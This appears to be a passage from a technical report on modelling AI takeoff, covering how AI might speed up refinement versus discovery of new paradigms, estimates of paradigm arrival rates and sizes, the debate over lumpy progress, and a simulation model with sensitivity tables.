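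Both versions may be right for different kinds of research. Developers know a good deal about how refinements behave as models grow, so they can test many of them on small models. They have no such experience with a new paradigm, and its advantage may appear only at full size. In that case σ would be lower for discovery than for refinement, and the same AI workforce would speed up discovery less. A paradigm whose advantage appeared in small experiments would be an exception.

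### Separate factors for refinement and discovery

A takeoff model can allow for all this with two multipliers:

speed of refinement = f × speed with human researchers alone

arrival rate of new paradigms = g × h

Here h is the arrival rate with human researchers alone, and g is a multiplier, not the growth rate it stood for in earlier sections. For example, if labour grows 100-fold and λ is 1, a σ of 1 for refinement gives f = 10, while a σ of 0.5 for discovery gives g = 2.

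The balance between f and g determines how much of a paradigm is left when the next one arrives. In the simplified model of exhaustion, researchers use up the remaining improvements at a rate δR. On average, the share still unused at the next discovery is

g·h ÷ (g·h + f·δR)

The table uses h = 0.1 and δR = 0.5.

| f | g | Average wait for a new paradigm | Improvements still unused when it arrives |
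|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 year | 17% |
| 10 | 2 | 5 years | 4% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 years | 2% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 year | 40% |

If f and g are equal, AI compresses the usual pattern into less time. If f is much larger than g, progress is very fast at first and then almost stops until the next discovery. Over the long run, f hardly affects the average rate of progress. If each paradigm adds ten doublings of software efficiency and old improvements stay useful, efficiency doubles 10·g·h times a year on average.

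Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up of 8 provides some evidence for f and is a possible starting value, although it covers all software progress. Nobody has measured g. Setting g equal to f, as a model with one technology level effectively does, is optimistic on present evidence, and g = 1 is a natural cautious choice. Even so, g could be below 1. For example, if λ = 1, laboratories moved half of their exploratory researchers to supervising agents that do refinement, and the agents discovered nothing themselves, g would be 0.5.

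Both factors can change over time. In the apple-picking model, f falls as agents run out of improvements they can reach, and it recovers when a better model or a new paradigm arrives. A modeller could hold g near 1 until agents start to pass tests like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran, then raise it.

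## Estimating how often paradigms arrive and how large they are

If AI adds little to discovery, a forecast of the next paradigm depends almost entirely on h, the arrival rate with human researchers alone. The obvious estimate of h is the number of past paradigms divided by the number of years, but that number depends on what counts as a paradigm.

### What to count

AI has had three main candidates for a paradigm shift since 2010. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach to image recognition around 2012. The transformer, a network design that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, followed in 2017. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, arrived in late 2024.

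Deep learning clearly qualifies as a paradigm, because it changed which improvements researchers looked for. The transformer and reasoning models are harder to classify. Researchers who adopted the transformer were still training neural networks on large amounts of data, so under a strict definition it was a refinement of deep learning. Reasoning models are themselves transformers, so they could be called a refinement too. Capability indices show an apparent break around 2024, but this doesn't settle whether reasoning models are a new paradigm, since higher spending could also have caused it.

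*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from a project that models the risks of advanced AI, uses a strict standard for what counts as a major paradigm. It suggests there have been three in the history of AI: knowledge engineering (experts writing rules by hand), deep search and deep learning. It also suggests there have been perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, including the transformer, but notes that the project has not settled on a definition of a breakthrough.

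### From a count to a rate

Even with an agreed rule, three events in 16 years are compatible with many values of h. Bayes' rule shows how plausible each value is. If paradigms follow a Poisson process, the chance of seeing k of them in T years is proportional to h^k · e^(−hT). The forecaster multiplies this by a prior, which expresses what she believed about h before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who knows very little, because it gives consistent answers whether she thinks in paradigms per year or years per paradigm. For a Poisson rate it is proportional to 1/√h, so

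plausibility of h ∝ h^(k − 1/2) · e^(−hT)

mean of h = (k + 1/2) ÷ T

The prior acts like half an extra event. Three events between 2010 and 2026 give a mean of 3.5/16, or 0.22 a year. Averaging over all the plausible values of h also gives a forecast:

chance of a new paradigm within t years = 1 − (T ÷ (T + t))^(k + 1/2)

The table applies these formulas to four counting rules. The last two rules use the counts from *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* and assume they still hold in 2026.

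| What counts | Events | Years | Mean h | 90% interval | Chance of one within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models | 3 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.07–0.44 | 61% |
| Deep learning only | 1 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.01–0.24 | 33% |
| Major paradigms since 1956 | 3 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.10 | 21% |
| Breakthroughs since 1956 | 30 | 70 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.57 | 88% |

The intervals reflect only chance variation in a short record, not uncertainty about the counting rule. That uncertainty matters more, because the last two rows cover the same seventy years and their means differ almost ninefold. The prior also matters when the count is very low. A flat prior, which treats all values of h as equally likely, would add one event to the count instead of half an event, raising the mean in the second row from 0.09 to 0.125.

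A modeller has to use the same rule for both the size and the frequency of paradigms, although no row is the correct one. Combining the arrival rate from the last row with the step size from the third would give a model in which a revolution the size of deep learning arrives every two or three years.

### Choosing the window in hindsight

The 2010 starting point falls just before deep learning took off. If a forecaster picked the window for that reason, it would have included deep learning whatever the value of h, so deep learning's inclusion is not evidence about h. A fairer method is to start the window when deep learning arrived, in 2012, and count only later events. Under the broad rule, this leaves two events in 14 years and lowers the mean only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.18. Under the strict rule, it leaves no events and lowers the mean from 0.09 to 0.04.

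The count for the end of the window is probably too low, because a paradigm discovered last year may still look like a minor paper. But it also includes reasoning models, which are so recent that people may later decide they were a refinement. Leaving out the last three years removes both problems and gives two events in 13 years, with a mean of 0.19. The broad estimate is therefore fairly robust to the choice of dates, while the strict one rests on a single event that the forecaster probably knew about when she chose the dates.

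Research effort also grew a great deal over this period. If it doubled every four years, the 16 years would contain only as much research as 5.4 years at today's level. If h rises in proportion to effort, its present value would then be 3.5/5.4, or 0.65 a year, three times the simple estimate. But if discoveries became harder to make as fast as effort grew, as in Segerstrom's quality ladder, a constant h would still be right. The gaps between the three events were about five and seven years, so they show no sign of acceleration, though two gaps are very weak evidence.

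### How much the transformer added

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They based this on results from more than 200 evaluations of language models.

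The apparent smoothness of this progress is largely an assumption. The paper's main equation makes efficiency grow at a constant exponential rate, so it could not have shown a jump. Alternative versions, in which the relation between scale and performance changes over time or between designs, predicted held-out data nearly as well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the trend. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most components saved less than half of the computing power. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so a modeller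 who combines gains from separate papers this way will overstate their total effect.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain in Ho's data at 22,000-fold, and most of the gap comes from scale. When they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. A modern transformer was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. At 2017 scale, the advantage was about 77-fold. Extrapolating to 2023 scale gives the following breakdown.

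| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

This total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better training data may explain some of the difference, and Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the earlier estimate is about ten times too high. Their own figures are also uncertain. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a very long extrapolation, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with transformers. The first two rows account for most of the gain even if the difference in scaling between the two designs is 25 per cent larger or smaller.

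The important result for a takeoff model is that the transformer has no single step size. It is better described as a moderate step followed by a steeper curve. Entering it as a 352-fold jump in 2017 would credit that year with gains that developers reached only after several years of growing their computing budgets about fourfold a year.

Measured progress can therefore also continue for years without any discovery. If developers keep training the same kind of modern transformer with increasing computing power, its efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but does not rise compared with a basic transformer. This supports Davidson and Houlden's decision to lower r for a takeoff with a fixed number of chips.

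There is less evidence on the other two candidates. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, but cost much more to run. The best evidence on deep learning comes from a study of jumps in technology generally.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which continued until 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 fields, from ship size to chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, counting jumps of at least ten years and calling those of at least a hundred years large. It found 88 jumps from 63 events, but only ten of those events produced a large jump that was also a clear break from a well-established trend.

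These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, large and clear jumps occurred on average only about once per thousand years in each trend, and accounted for 14 per cent of total progress. The transformer's 72 per cent is consistent with this, because a discovery can account for most of the progress in a field without causing a large jump if its benefits arrive over several years.

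AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, did not improve image-recognition accuracy by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. That rate comes from only two years of competition results, so this is a weak test. Still, a list of discontinuities would leave out AlexNet, the one event that every counting rule includes.

Several of the trends changed speed after a new technology arrived, but the size of the jump poorly predicted how much the speed changed.

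| Trend | New technology | Jump, in years of earlier progress | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic, 1987 | 140 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 19 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled car | Under 10 | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

The smallest jump preceded the largest acceleration. This fits the economic models of exhaustion and renewal, in which a discovery matters mainly for the refinements it makes possible. But three cases from a sample of likely jumps cannot show how often this happens.

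The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons improved energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. A new AI paradigm could similarly make a system learn much more from each example but reduce cost only slightly.

### Breakthrough patents

The measure behind Jones's count of breakthrough patents is closer to the idea of a discovery. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010, giving more weight to terms that were rare at the time. Each patent's score is

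importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous five

Kelly and colleagues adjust for differences between years and call the top tenth of patents breakthroughs. To check the measure, they scored about 250 famous inventions, which on average ranked above 74 per cent of all patents, compared with only 54 per cent when ranked by citations. The measure still makes serious mistakes, such as ranking pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

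This patent measure can't provide a value for h, because it counts a fixed tenth of patents as breakthroughs. That is over 5,000 a year, so most of them are far smaller than a paradigm. But the measure can show whether breakthroughs cluster. Relative to population, they came in three waves, in 1870–1880, 1920–1935 and from 1985 onwards. Similar waves in AI would be another reason to doubt a constant h. The measure needs ten years of later patents, so, like citations, it comes too late to identify a new paradigm during a takeoff.

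### The dispute over lumpiness

Forecasters have argued for years about whether AI progress is lumpy, meaning that much of it comes in a few large advances. Hanson argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that it probably isn't. Research on innovation finds that most of the value usually comes from many small advances, and he sees no sign that AI is different. He proposes testing this with citations, since a larger advance should attract more of them. In most fields, citations have almost the same distribution after dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers.

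Hanson raises the objection that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case every field would look alike even if the real sizes differed greatly, but he thinks this unlikely. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that AI is exceptional, but a weaker one to ignore large advances, because the distribution that fields share is quite unequal. It is roughly lognormal, and if the logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.3, the top tenth of papers receive about half of all citations and the top hundredth about 15 per cent.

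In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that AI progress should be smooth because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody will usually make it first. Before there is AI that can transform the world, there should be AI that is nearly as good and has nearly as much effect. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

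In a 2021 debate with Christiano about this argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, accepted that worse versions come first but denied that they have nearly the same effect. He gave three examples. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go performance. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world.

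Christiano replies to the last example that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly. The data from AI Impacts give this some support. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in features of products such as ship size or building height, which were rarely the main purpose of the work. The six trends that measured something closer to how well a product did its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day, contained only two jumps, neither large. Six trends are too few to rule out exceptions, and Go strength, which AlphaGo's developers were trying to improve, looks like one.

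Defenders of smooth progress can reply that few people were working on Go, and that jumps are rarer in crowded fields. The prediction then depends on how broadly one defines a field. AI research as a whole is very crowded, but an untried approach may have only a handful of people working on it.

### Observations that would separate the views

Christiano's test, whether world output doubles in four years, is precise but would give a result late. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 per cent until a sudden end, so a four-year doubling would be strong evidence against his view. Ordinary growth up to that point is consistent with both views.

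Hanson's conditions are easier to check. He says that unusually concentrated citations in machine learning would change his mind, and that two very large advances in a row would be stronger evidence than one. Comparing systems released in the same month could help explain the 2024 break, and it would help here too. If Christiano is right, the first system to use a new approach should usually be only slightly ahead of its best rival on a task where both developers were trying hard to improve.

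*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* contains the version of the dispute most useful for a takeoff model, which is whether the main improvement will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems on steeper ones. A new paradigm that starts out worse but improves faster would fit part of both views, because it would overtake the old one without a jump and then speed up progress. To tell whether a new approach is on a steeper curve, researchers would have to train it at several sizes early on and compare its slope with that of existing systems. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer, but only years after it was introduced.

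### Why three steps cannot reveal the tail

Even if everyone agreed on the past steps, there would be too few of them to show how large the next one could be. Suppose that a paradigm must improve software at least eightfold (three doublings) to count, and that three past paradigms improved it by factors of 10, 16 and 77. The first and last match the estimates for reasoning models and for the transformer at 2017 scale, while 16 is invented. Measured in doublings, the steps are 3.3, 4 and 6.3. Two distributions fitted to these values are

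thin tail: chance that a step exceeds x doublings = e^(−(x − 3) ÷ 1.53)

heavy tail: chance that a step exceeds x doublings = (3 ÷ x)^2.66

The three steps are about 1.2 times as likely under the thin-tailed version as under the heavy-tailed one, which is practically no evidence either way. The two versions' forecasts are similar for steps of the size already seen but very different for larger ones.

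| Size of the next paradigm | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 64-fold | 14% | 16% |
| At least 1,000-fold | 1% | 4% |
| At least a million-fold | 0.0015% | 0.6% |

With h at 0.22, the chance of at least one thousandfold step within ten years is about 2 per cent in one case and 8 per cent in the other. The two cases differ even more in the spread of outcomes, because the variance of growth depends on the square of the step size.

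If the heavy-tailed version were true, it would take roughly 30 paradigms on average, or about 140 years at the same arrival rate, for the data to favour it by 20 to 1. Counting smaller breakthroughs would supply more cases, but the modeller would have to assume that large and small advances follow the same curve.

A single enormous step would be much more informative. Hanson compares AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, to one large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes tend to be. That is reasonable for earthquakes because seismologists have thousands on record, but with only three paradigms on record, the shape of the distribution is still uncertain. A million-fold step would be about 90 times as likely under the heavy tail as under the thin one, and would outweigh all the evidence from the first three steps.

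## Building and testing the combined model

The economic models supply the parts for a takeoff model in which paradigms run out and new ones replace them. Five numbered lines of pseudocode can combine these parts. The pseudocode measures software in doublings, and "room" is the number of doublings that refining the current paradigm can still yield.

```
each week:
1  gain = f × pace × slowdown, but never more than room
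   software = software + gain;  room = room − gain
2  with probability g × h ÷ 52, researchers discover a paradigm
3     if so, draw its room and its returns to research
4     switch to it once it outperforms the old one
5  when developers deploy a new AI system, update f and g
```

Pace is the weekly rate of refinement by human researchers alone. AI speeds up refinement by a factor of f and discovery by a factor of g, and h is the arrival rate without AI.

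1. Refinement uses up a finite stock, as in Young's model of bounded learning and Olsson's model of technological opportunity. The slowdown factor starts at 1 and may fall as researchers use up the easy improvements.
2. Random discovery comes from Aghion and Howitt's quality ladder, where innovations arrive more often when more people look for them. A modeller who thinks each discovery makes the next one harder can lower h after every success, as Li's version implies.
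3. The new ceiling comes from Olsson, and the new returns come from models of growth regimes. A discovery does not raise the software level itself, only how far and how easily later research can raise it.
4. The slow start is optional and comes from models of general-purpose technologies. The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that it would be short. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and laboratories now have the computing power already. That is plausible if the new paradigm runs well on existing chips.
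5. The feedback loop is the idea production function with AI as the workforce, which Forethought turned into a rule for successive doubling times. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats paradigm shifts and self-improvement as separate pathways that can boost each other, and here they do so through g.

Deleting lines 2 to 4 and making the room infinite gives back the continuous multiplier of Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy.

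### An illustrative case

The numbers in this case are illustrative. Software doubles every three months before automation, and automation makes refinement eight times as fast, so a doubling then takes about 11 days. The three-month doubling time and the eightfold speed-up are Forethought's central values, but here the speed-up stays constant. The case also assumes that refinement continues at full pace until the paradigm has no room left for improvement, and that a new paradigm can be used immediately.

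Suppose the present paradigm has six orders of magnitude left. That is 19.9 doublings, so it runs out after about 7.5 months. With h = 0.2 a year, the chance that no new paradigm has arrived by then is

e^(−g × 0.2 × 7.5/12)

| | Discovery twice as fast (g = 2) | Discovery eight times as fast (g = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress stalls at 7.5 months | 78% | 37% |
| Average length of a stall | 2.5 years | 7.5 months |
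| Chance of no new paradigm within a year | 67% | 20% |

A continuous multiplier with the same starting values produces no stall. Software efficiency keeps doubling every 11 days and is about four billion times its starting level after a year.

The chance of a stall can also be written as

e^(−(g ÷ f) × h × years of refinement left at the human pace)

Six orders of magnitude would take human researchers five years at their present pace. If AI speeds up refinement and discovery equally, the chance of a stall is therefore 37 per cent whether the speed-up is twofold or a hundredfold.

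The result depends heavily on whether g is closer to 2 or to 8. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so running more copies of an AI system does not produce them sooner, though a system that thinks faster can. In Forethought's simple calculation, extra copies account for a factor of 2.8 in the speed-up. Dividing an eightfold speed-up by that factor gives a g of about 3 and a 69 per cent chance of a stall. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it would fail if many copies could each try a different unlikely idea.

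Astral Codex Ten expects any stall to be much shorter than 2.5 years. It argues that laboratories have little reason to pursue new paradigms while scaling still works, but already have proposals for them. If scaling stopped working, laboratories would try these proposals during "a few months of confusion", and then progress would resume at the old rate. *From AGI to ASI* also suggests that researchers may pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling. In the pseudocode, g would then rise when room runs out. For stalls to last four months on average, paradigms would have to arrive three times a year, 15 times as often as with human researchers alone.

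This could happen if the proposals are good and easy to test. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might reduce performance at small scale and improve it at large scale, so small tests could miss its benefit.

The sudden stop is also a simplification. The next table shows how many doublings software achieves without a new paradigm, under different assumptions about the ceiling.

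| Refinement near the ceiling | After 7.5 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling (continuous multiplier) | 20 | 32 | 64 |
| Full pace, then a sudden stop | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pace proportional to the room left | 12.6 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Forethought's rule, with r starting at 1.2 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 18.6 |

In the last two rows, software is still improving two to three times as fast as before automation by the time the sudden-stop version has stalled. The slowdown would be spread over many months, so it would be harder to date than the worked case suggests, and laboratories would have more time to look for an alternative.

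### Continuous or discrete time

Line 5 updates the speed-ups only when developers deploy a new system. A differential equation would update them at every instant, which would make a large difference if the loop accelerates.

Ord's August 2026 paper explains why. It defines the generation time as the time for one pass round the feedback loop, and proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains from all those passes must add up to infinity.

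Suppose the first pass takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many passes then fit into two years, so capability grows without limit in that time even if each pass adds only a fixed amount. If the passes instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit. Capability then stays finite at every date, however much each pass adds.

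Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square of A, and the continuous equation reaches infinity after 12 months. If the AI doing the research improves only once every three months, A has grown just 3.7-fold by that date and about 3,200-fold after two years. Growth is still explosive, but a forecaster using the continuous version would predict it much too early.

A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor reason to predict a sudden takeoff, unless there is also reason to think the generation time can keep falling. Ord thinks it is very unlikely that the generation time can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and instructions), take seconds to try. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

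Forethought tested one way of allowing for this in a variant of its simulation, where training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and developers use some of their software gains to shorten training. The chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changed. But the variant lets training time keep halving, so it does not test what would happen if it reached a minimum.

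In the illustrative case the speed-up is constant, so discrete steps would change the timing by no more than a generation or so. The steps would still be large, because a three-month training run would span eight doublings, making each new system about 256 times as efficient as the last. If the loop accelerates, the modeller should use either discrete generations with a minimum length or a differential equation with a delay, which Ord shows has similar dynamics. The minimum length may need to rise again after a discovery, because developers might have to train the first systems of a new paradigm from scratch.

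### Counting past paradigms twice

The three-month doubling time comes from years in which developers adopted major new methods. A modeller counts the gains from those methods twice by using this doubling time as the pace of refinement and also adding a jump in efficiency for each discovery.

The error appears when the model is applied to past progress. In the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer contributed 352-fold of a total gain of about 3,360-fold. If refinement follows the whole trend and the transformer's jump comes on top of it, the model gives a gain of 1.2 million-fold for the same period.

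One remedy is to exclude the transformer's contribution from the pace. This removes 72 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms, and lengthens the doubling time from 3 months to nearly 11. In the illustrative case, the paradigm would then last 27 months instead of 7.5, and the chance of a stall with g = 2 would fall from 78 to 41 per cent.

That correction is probably too large for this model, because here a discovery only creates room for later refinement, which produces all the gains. Much of the transformer's contribution should therefore be counted in the pace. It is safer to leave the pace unchanged and give discoveries no jump of their own, as in line 3. But the estimate of r still needs correcting for past paradigms.

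### Mixing units

The ceiling and the pace must refer to the same quantity, which is easy to get wrong. Forethought estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months, including improvements made after training. Its estimate of the doubling time drops to three months when it measures software in equivalent numbers of AI researchers, because better training also makes each researcher more capable. If the six orders of magnitude refer to training efficiency, the paradigm in the illustrative case lasts 15 months, and the chances of a stall fall from 78 and 37 per cent to 61 and 14 per cent.

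*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a third rate. The training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic training objective fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months.

The symbol r also has two meanings. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas Forethought uses it for the returns to research. With labour as the only input, both equal 1 at the same threshold, but at λ = 1 and β = 2/3, Ord's r is 1.33 and Forethought's is 1.5. Copying a value from one model to the other would therefore change how fast progress accelerates.

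### Parameters that the data cannot separate

Some very different assumptions produce exactly the same past. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, software progress sustains its own acceleration if

(1 − β) + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

where each effect is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1 per cent. With other inputs fixed, the growth record reveals only the total. A total of 1.1 could be 0.5 + 0.6, in which AI does much of the work of keeping progress going, or 0.95 + 0.15, in which ideas hardly get harder to find. If a shortage of chips later halved the second term, the first total would fall to 0.8 and progress would slow. The second would fall only to 1.025, and progress would keep accelerating.

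Even a perfectly measured total would not establish whether an explosion will occur, because returns may change later. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without a strong assumption about the form of the equation. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how well researchers can replace computing power add to the uncertainty.

A modeller can detect this problem by comparing a parameter's allowed range before and after fitting. If the range barely changes, the data contained little information about the parameter, and the forecast depends on the starting assumption. It also helps to sample the quantities that the evidence measures. For example, Forethought's evidence is about r, so it samples r directly and derives β from it.

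### Refills that decide the result

The refill, meaning the room for improvement in each new paradigm, is the easiest assumption to overlook because it has no effect on the first stall. But the modeller's choice of refill can determine whether automation speeds up long-run progress at all. With g = 2 and h = 0.2, paradigms arrive every 2.5 years on average. If each adds two orders of magnitude, software improves by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year in the long run, which is slower than the present human pace of 1.2. If each adds ten, the long-run rate is 4.

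History provides a partial check. Over a long period, human researchers cannot use up room faster than discoveries create it, so

average refill ≥ doublings a year ÷ h

At four doublings a year and h = 0.2, the average refill must be at least 20 doublings, or six orders of magnitude. With h = 0.05, the value from the strictest count of past paradigms, it would have to be 24 orders of magnitude, which is more than Forethought's highest estimate of the distance to the limit of all software. A modeller who chooses an h this low must assume that recent progress has been using up room for improvement created earlier and cannot last.

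If the two sides are equal, meaning past researchers used up room as fast as they created it, h drops out of the long-run forecast. Progress is then g times as fast as before automation, provided refinement speeds up at least as much. But AI has had so few paradigms that its recent record may be far from a long-run average.

### An average that almost never happens

The next table gives the outcomes of the illustrative case after one year, assuming that each new paradigm adds another six orders of magnitude.

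| Software gain after one year | g = 2 | g = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Six orders of magnitude (no new paradigm) | 67% | 20% |
| Between 6 and 9.6 (progress stalls, then resumes) | 11% | 17% |
| 9.6 orders of magnitude (no stall) | 22% | 63% |
| Average, in orders of magnitude | 7.0 | 8.6 |

With g = 2, the average gain is 7.0 orders of magnitude, but only about 3 per cent of runs end within half an order of magnitude of that figure. A smooth model fitted to the average would describe almost none of them. A chart of only the average path hides this spread, so a modeller should also plot individual runs and report the chance of a stall separately from its expected length.

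### Comparing it with a smooth model

The combined model has more parameters than a continuous multiplier, so it will usually fit past data at least as well. A fairer test is to fit both models to data up to a certain year, forecast the following years, and repeat this with later cutoff years.

Models with a ceiling have a poor record in tests of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted a levelling-off, but the next AI model departed from the predicted path. Forecasts of solar power made a similar mistake year after year. Growth does eventually level off, but these forecasters expected it too soon. The combined model would have the same fault if its estimated ceiling always lay just above the latest data and rose whenever new data arrived.

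The comparison also needs a proper score, which forecasters can expect to maximise only by stating the probabilities they believe. The most common is the logarithmic score, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened. Squared error is less suitable because it rewards a forecast of the average, even if the average almost never happens.

Suppose the smooth model gives each year a 5 per cent chance of very slow progress, and the combined model gives it 15 per cent. After ten held-out years, their scores imply the following:

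| Very slow years out of ten | Better model | How many times as likely it made the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Smooth | 3.0 |
| 1 | Combined | 1.1 |
| 2 | Combined | 3.7 |

None of these results would be decisive, and AI has little more than ten years of useful data. Anyone who builds the model today also knows when the transformer arrived, so even a test on held-out years partly reflects hindsight. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem, but they take years to score.

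Other technologies have longer records. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of engine in the airspeed record, each improving steadily until it neared its limits. Such records can test whether a model with ceilings and refills does better than a smooth curve in general, but they cannot supply values of h or g for AI.

Lindy's law is a simple rule that makes a useful third competitor. It predicts that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Astral Codex Ten dates the present AI trend to 2019, which under this rule implies a 22 per cent chance that the trend will end within two years. A complicated model that predicts held-out data no better than this rule adds little as a forecasting tool.

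The modeller must also choose what to forecast. Ord warns that a time horizon could go to infinity just because AI became perfectly reliable at one fairly narrow kind of task. A smooth model might then seem wrong even though there had been no explosion in AI research. Software efficiency at a fixed amount of computing power is closer to what the combined model describes.

### Reporting what drives the outcome

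Each forecast should come with a table showing what happens when one assumption changes. In this table for the illustrative case, g starts at 2 and the other values stay as before.

| Assumption changed | Range | Chance of a stall | Long-run progress, orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | 2.4 |
| Speed-up of refinement, f | 2 to 32 | 37% to 94% | 2.4 |
| Speed-up of discovery, g | 1 to 8 | 88% to 37% | 1.2 to 9.6 |
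| Arrival rate, h | 0.05 to 0.44 | 94% to 58% | 0.6 to 5.3 |
| Room left now, orders of magnitude | 2 to 10 | 92% to 66% | 2.4 |
| Room in each new paradigm, orders of magnitude | 2 to 10 | 78% | 0.8 to 4.0 |

Better estimates of g would improve both the prediction of a stall and the long-run forecast, while better estimates of f, which takeoff modellers have studied most, would improve only the prediction of a stall.

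Such a table should also include changes to a model's structure. When Forethought started its simulation before full automation instead of after it, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent, partly because the earlier start called for higher values of r and a more distant limit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new version of the AI Futures Model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A significant part of the change came from predicting smaller speed-ups before full automation.

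AI companies could narrow some of these ranges. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Estimating g would also require separate figures for advances that refine an existing approach and advances that open a new one.
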